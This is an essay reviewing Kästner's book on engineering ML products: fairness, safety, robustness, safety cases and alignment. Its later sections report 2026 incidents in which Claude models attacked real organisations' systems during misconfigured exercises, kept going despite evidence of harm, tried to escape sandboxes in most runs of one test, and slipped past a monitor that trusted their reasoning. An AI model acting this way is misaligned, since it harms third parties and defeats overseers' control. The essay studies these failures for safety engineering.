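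Components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. Engineers normally rely on specifications to divide a system into parts and combine them again. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue that the lack of specifications for models undermines this approach and affects how developers reuse, test and debug the parts.

In the translation glasses, for example, suppose the text-reading model gets 98 percent of characters right and the translation model works well on error-free text. If the reading errors were independent, only about two thirds of 20-character signs would reach the translation model without a mistake (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Testing each model separately would not reveal how bad the resulting translations are. On the train, the door controller could act on an image that is already a second old, even if the vision model is accurate and the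 controller follows its rules. Tests of the complete train could find this problem if they included someone stepping in at the last moment. But they can cover only a few combinations of light, crowding and timing, and people who know they are in a test may behave more carefully than commuters.

Data from the product in use can fill some of these gaps. When a model runs on a server, developers can give different versions to different users and quickly withdraw a bad one. This is harder on devices, which may be offline when developers want to reverse a change. The train operator shouldn't experiment with passengers' safety in any case, but it could run a new model alongside the old one and record the new model's predictions without letting it control the doors.

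Rare accidents are difficult to measure this way. If a new door system trapped one person per million closings, a trial of 100,000 closings would have about a 90 percent chance of recording no accident. Records can also be incomplete, since a passenger who pulls free may never report the incident.

### Language-model products

Several of these methods carry over to products built on language models, with some changes. A summary of an email discussion has many acceptable versions, so Kästner suggests having people judge it or checking properties such as length and factual accuracy, sometimes with a second model. Developers can also use a language model to write test cases, such as sarcastic product reviews. Drift is harder to define because these models are trained on so much text that it is difficult to tell which inputs are unlike their training data.

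In the autumn 2025 lecture, Kästner and Vasilescu have students draw a fault tree for a service that features generated music on its front page, where the failure is a song with lyrics that denigrate minorities. Their reading list includes *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a paper by Hong, Timperley and Kästner about using language models to support safety engineering. Using a model this way might reduce the paperwork, but a team would still need to check for anything it overlooked. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether fault trees, FMEA or HAZOP reduce harm in language-model products, so the main argument for using them there is their long use in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

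## Responsible engineering, safety and AI alignment

The last part of Kästner's book is about what developers owe the people their products affect. In the first chapter of that part, *Responsible Engineering*, he notes that most software licences disclaim all liability, which has made even negligence claims difficult. He doesn't think this legal protection settles what developers owe.

### Who is responsible, and for what

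Kästner distinguishes law, which the state enforces, from ethics, which guides a person's judgement of right and wrong. The main penalty for ignoring ethics is public anger. His example is Martin Shkreli, the drug-company head who raised the price of a 60-year-old medicine from $13 to $750 a pill, which was legal but widely condemned. Professional ethics are the standards a profession sets for its members. The ACM, a computing society, tells members in its code to avoid harm, but it can't fine anyone or take them to court. Kästner concedes that ethical behaviour often depends on individuals wanting to be good, or at least to look good.

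They also need to notice when a decision has ethical consequences. A data scientist who adjusts a model to get more clicks on advertisements may end up promoting posts that make teenagers depressed. This harm is easy to miss because the change might take only a few lines of code and the task would have no obvious connection to teenagers.

The chapters that follow cover two supporting techniques, versioning and explainability, and four areas of concern: fairness; safety; security and privacy; and transparency and accountability. Versioning lets a team trace a prediction back to the exact model and data behind it, and explainability helps people understand why the model made it. For example, if a lender uses a model to decide on mortgages, a rejected applicant may want to know why. The lender then needs to find the version that made the decision and explain the result, and someone on the staff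 needs the authority to change the decision.

Kästner wants teams to plan for fairness in the whole system as well as in the model, and mortgage lending shows why. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 800 in the first group and 600 in the second would repay. A perfect model would approve everyone who would repay and no one else, which is fair by one common definition. But the approval rates would be 80 and 60 percent, which is unfair by another. To make the rates equal, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who wouldn't. Because the model is already perfect, improving it can't resolve the conflict, and the lender has to choose which definition to follow within the limits of discrimination law.

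The rest of the product can also be unfair, in ways that an audit of the model alone could miss. The lender might advertise only in wealthy neighbourhoods, or let loan officers overturn rejections for customers they like. The lender also learns only whether the people it approved repaid, so it may never discover that it was wrong to reject the others.

### Reliability is not safety

In *Safety*, Kästner defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that causes harm, which can include stress, financial loss and pollution. A system is safe if, as a whole, it avoids accidents, or at least keeps them rare and limits the damage. This differs from reliability, which is how rarely a part fails to do what it should. A system can be unsafe even if every part works as specified, as happened with the plane in Warsaw.

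Kästner illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a pressure tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often. But when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. If thicker walls halved the number of bursts but tripled the damage from each, the expected damage would rise by half. A relief valve that lets gas out when the pressure gets too high can make even a thin-walled tank safer, though the valve could stick, so someone has to inspect it.

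A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but a mistake can still do as much harm as before. Kästner suggests feeding wrong predictions into a running product, so that its developers have to make sure the rest of the system can handle them.

He makes the same criticism of robustness, which researchers often present as a safety measure. A prediction is robust if small changes to the input don't change it. For a model f, an input x and any nearby input x′, the condition is:

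d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here d measures how different the two inputs are, and ε is the largest difference allowed. For a traffic-sign model, the nearby inputs might be slightly blurred or tilted versions of the same photograph. The designers must decide which changes matter, because a model that handles blur may still fail when the sign has stickers on it. No useful model is robust for every input, since some inputs always lie close to the boundary between two answers.

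Like the other invariants that testers check, robustness doesn't show that a prediction is right. But a product can still check it and switch to a backup when a prediction isn't robust. The methods that give firm guarantees often take as much computation as several thousand ordinary predictions. If one prediction took 10 milliseconds, running 3,000 in sequence would take 30 seconds, which is far too long for a moving car.

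The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) starts from much the same position. The committee found that learned components have significant error rates and that the surrounding system has to allow for them. If a car's vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, for instance, the car should slow down to get a better look.

However, the committee asks more of the model than Kästner does. It wants each learned component to estimate its own uncertainty accurately and to raise an alarm when an input is unlike its training data. It also concludes that current components fall short of safety-critical standards and need redesigning to keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions they are meant for. The committee acknowledges that developers can't check before release whether the unfamiliar inputs they used for testing resemble the ones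 that will turn up later.

The difference is mostly in emphasis, and it partly reflects the products each considers. A toaster can switch itself off whenever something seems wrong, but a car on a motorway has no equally safe action. Braking for every doubtful shadow would cause accidents, so the accuracy of the car's model matters much more.

### Safety cases and safety culture

Since nobody can guarantee that a complex product is safe, developers try to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. One way is a safety case, a structured argument that divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the train door in the book's running example, the main claim might be that the door won't injure passengers. One smaller claim could be that the pressure sensor stops the door in time, with test results as evidence. A reviewer then judges whether the evidence is strong enough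 and whether the smaller claims together support the main one.

A safety case makes an argument easier to inspect, but reviewers may check the evidence in front of them without asking which hazard is missing. In the door example, every smaller claim could be true even if nobody had considered the operator's manual override. Kästner also warns that people can mistake a safety case for a proof.

Kästner has a similar worry about hazard analysis. A team that only wants to satisfy a regulator can fill in the tables with problems it has already solved. This may protect the company in court, but it does little for safety. In a team with a good safety culture, people can report a problem without being blamed, and the team will delay a release or drop a feature to fix it. He admits that such a culture is slow to build and usually needs strong leadership.

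### Alignment as a requirements problem

Kästner's two pages on AI alignment come at the end of the safety chapter, in text he last updated in June 2024. He describes the alignment problem as the challenge of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people intend, and calls it "a requirements engineering problem". If developers reward a delivery robot only for arriving quickly, it may drive dangerously fast and endanger cyclists. It would then meet the stated objective, which left out things the designers took for granted. He also mentions a Tetris program that learned to pause the game forever to avoid losing.

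Kästner thinks it may be impossible to write objectives that fully capture what people want, and he recommends asking about misaligned objectives in the hazard analysis of any product with a learned component. But he believes that ordinary safety engineering is the best way to deal with most practical safety problems, and that alignment is "not usually a serious safety concern" for the products the book covers. He expects alignment to become a more serious concern as systems gain autonomy, and says it might even pose existential risks if anyone builds artificial general intelligence. The email agent in his course's 2025 lecture is closer to an autonomous system than the book's products are.

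The requirements view leaves out part of the problem. A team could write the right objective and still get a model that has learned something else, because training only favours behaviour that scores well on the training examples. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward only for handing the parcel to the right customer, but every customer in training has a green door. A robot that heads for green doors would score as well as one that looks for the customer, and the difference would only show when a customer had a door of another colour. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A better objective wouldn't prevent it, though more varied training might. Kästner knows the mechanism, which can also lead a model to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, but he treats it as an ordinary cause of wrong predictions and not as part of alignment.

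Kästner's methods do suggest a reply, since a wrong prediction is a single event in the fault trees of *Planning for Mistakes*, whatever caused it. A speed limiter will slow the robot whether the cause is a badly written objective, a badly learned one or a broken camera, so the team doesn't have to know which.

This is a good reply for a model that makes one prediction at a time. It is weaker for an agent that works towards a goal over many steps, because the agent may look for a way round an obstacle. If a safeguard lets through 1 percent of attempts, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts will get past it at least once about 63 percent of the time. The team also has to list possible failures in advance, and an agent that can run any command has far more ways to fail than a door sensor.

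Kästner asks designers to allow for human attackers who exploit a model's weaknesses. A natural extension of the book would be to treat the agent itself as a possible attacker and apply threat modelling, in which security engineers work out what an attacker might try. The safeguards most likely to hold up are those the agent can't influence, such as a computer with no network connection.

### The incidents of 2026

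In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which that last safeguard was missing. It announced three of them in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and analysed them in more depth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each case, testers had given a Claude model a security exercise with a fictional target and said it was running in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connected, and the models entered real organisations' systems.

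The book's methods deal well with part of this. "The test computer cannot reach the internet" was a false assumption about the environment. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. This is further evidence against Kästner's remark that sandboxing seems "less relevant" for containing models.

The instructions were incomplete too, because they didn't specify which systems the model could attack. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional one. When investigators reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer requirements would probably have helped in that case.

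They seem less likely to have been enough for another model, Claude Mythos 5. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the environment as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. The investigators edited the record to make that evidence clearer and ran the model again. It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

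In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models' conduct was misaligned in two ways. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what had happened.

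There is now a public argument about whether the setup or the models' conduct was at fault. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who says that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Both explanations are partly right, because working isolation would have prevented the break-ins but would not have changed how the models behave when isolation fails.

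Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that is harder to blame on the setup. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Outside security exercises, in simulated coding and data-engineering tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in about 60 percent of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

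Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a second model that reviews records of what an agent has done, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent. The agent's judgement and the monitor's, two safeguards a designer might have counted on, had failed for the same reason. Of the results, this one bears most directly on Kästner's methods, because he warns about this kind of dependence between components and would recommend a design change like hiding the reasoning from the monitor.

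Training the model differently also helped. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 with more exercises in appropriate behaviour, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. The company now thinks leaving such exercises out was a mistake. Some of the improvement therefore has to come from the model, even though the system around it failed first.

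All of this happened in tests with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Kästner's judgement about alignment still seems right for a transcription service or a tax program, but alignment is now an ordinary safety concern for a product that gives an agent tools and a network connection. He was right to link the danger to autonomy, but it appeared in narrow, assigned tasks, well short of the scenarios he associates with existential risk.

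### A safety case for a model

Anthropic has also published something close to a safety case for its models, the *Risk Report* (2026). The part on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight main claims, several with subclaims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, which is the kind of claim reviewers of a safety case find hardest to check.

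METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. A safety case can therefore reach a conclusion that is probably true without giving good enough reasons for it. Reassurance that depends on limited capabilities will also stop being valid as the models improve. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but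 it made no redactions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether training has only taught it to pass. A safety case for an agent has to rely much more on judgement than one for a train's door sensor, which an engineer can test against a known standard.

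### Regulation since the book

Kästner finished the book's discussion of regulation in late 2023, before the European Union's AI Act became law. In *Responsible Engineering*, he describes the Act's bans on uses such as social scoring, and its requirements for risk assessment, documentation and human oversight in high-risk areas such as hiring and education. He notes that it was still unclear what evidence companies would need to show compliance. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans began to apply in February 2025. The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which Kästner had listed among the high-risk uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements, which were due to take effect in August 2026.

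He also discusses President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which directed US agencies to develop AI standards and proposed that developers of very large models report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the printed book came out.

Kästner points out that nobody outside a company can enforce its promises to regulate itself. He describes the complaint that some firms practice "ethics washing", which means talking about ethics mainly to avoid regulation. Some critics also accuse companies of warning about distant dangers to distract from present harms or to make their products sound more powerful. Kästner still takes the subject seriously, because hazard analysis and human supervision can reduce harm whatever a company's motives are. He advises developers not to wait for regulation, and the fact that the executive order lasted less than 15 months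 supports his advice.
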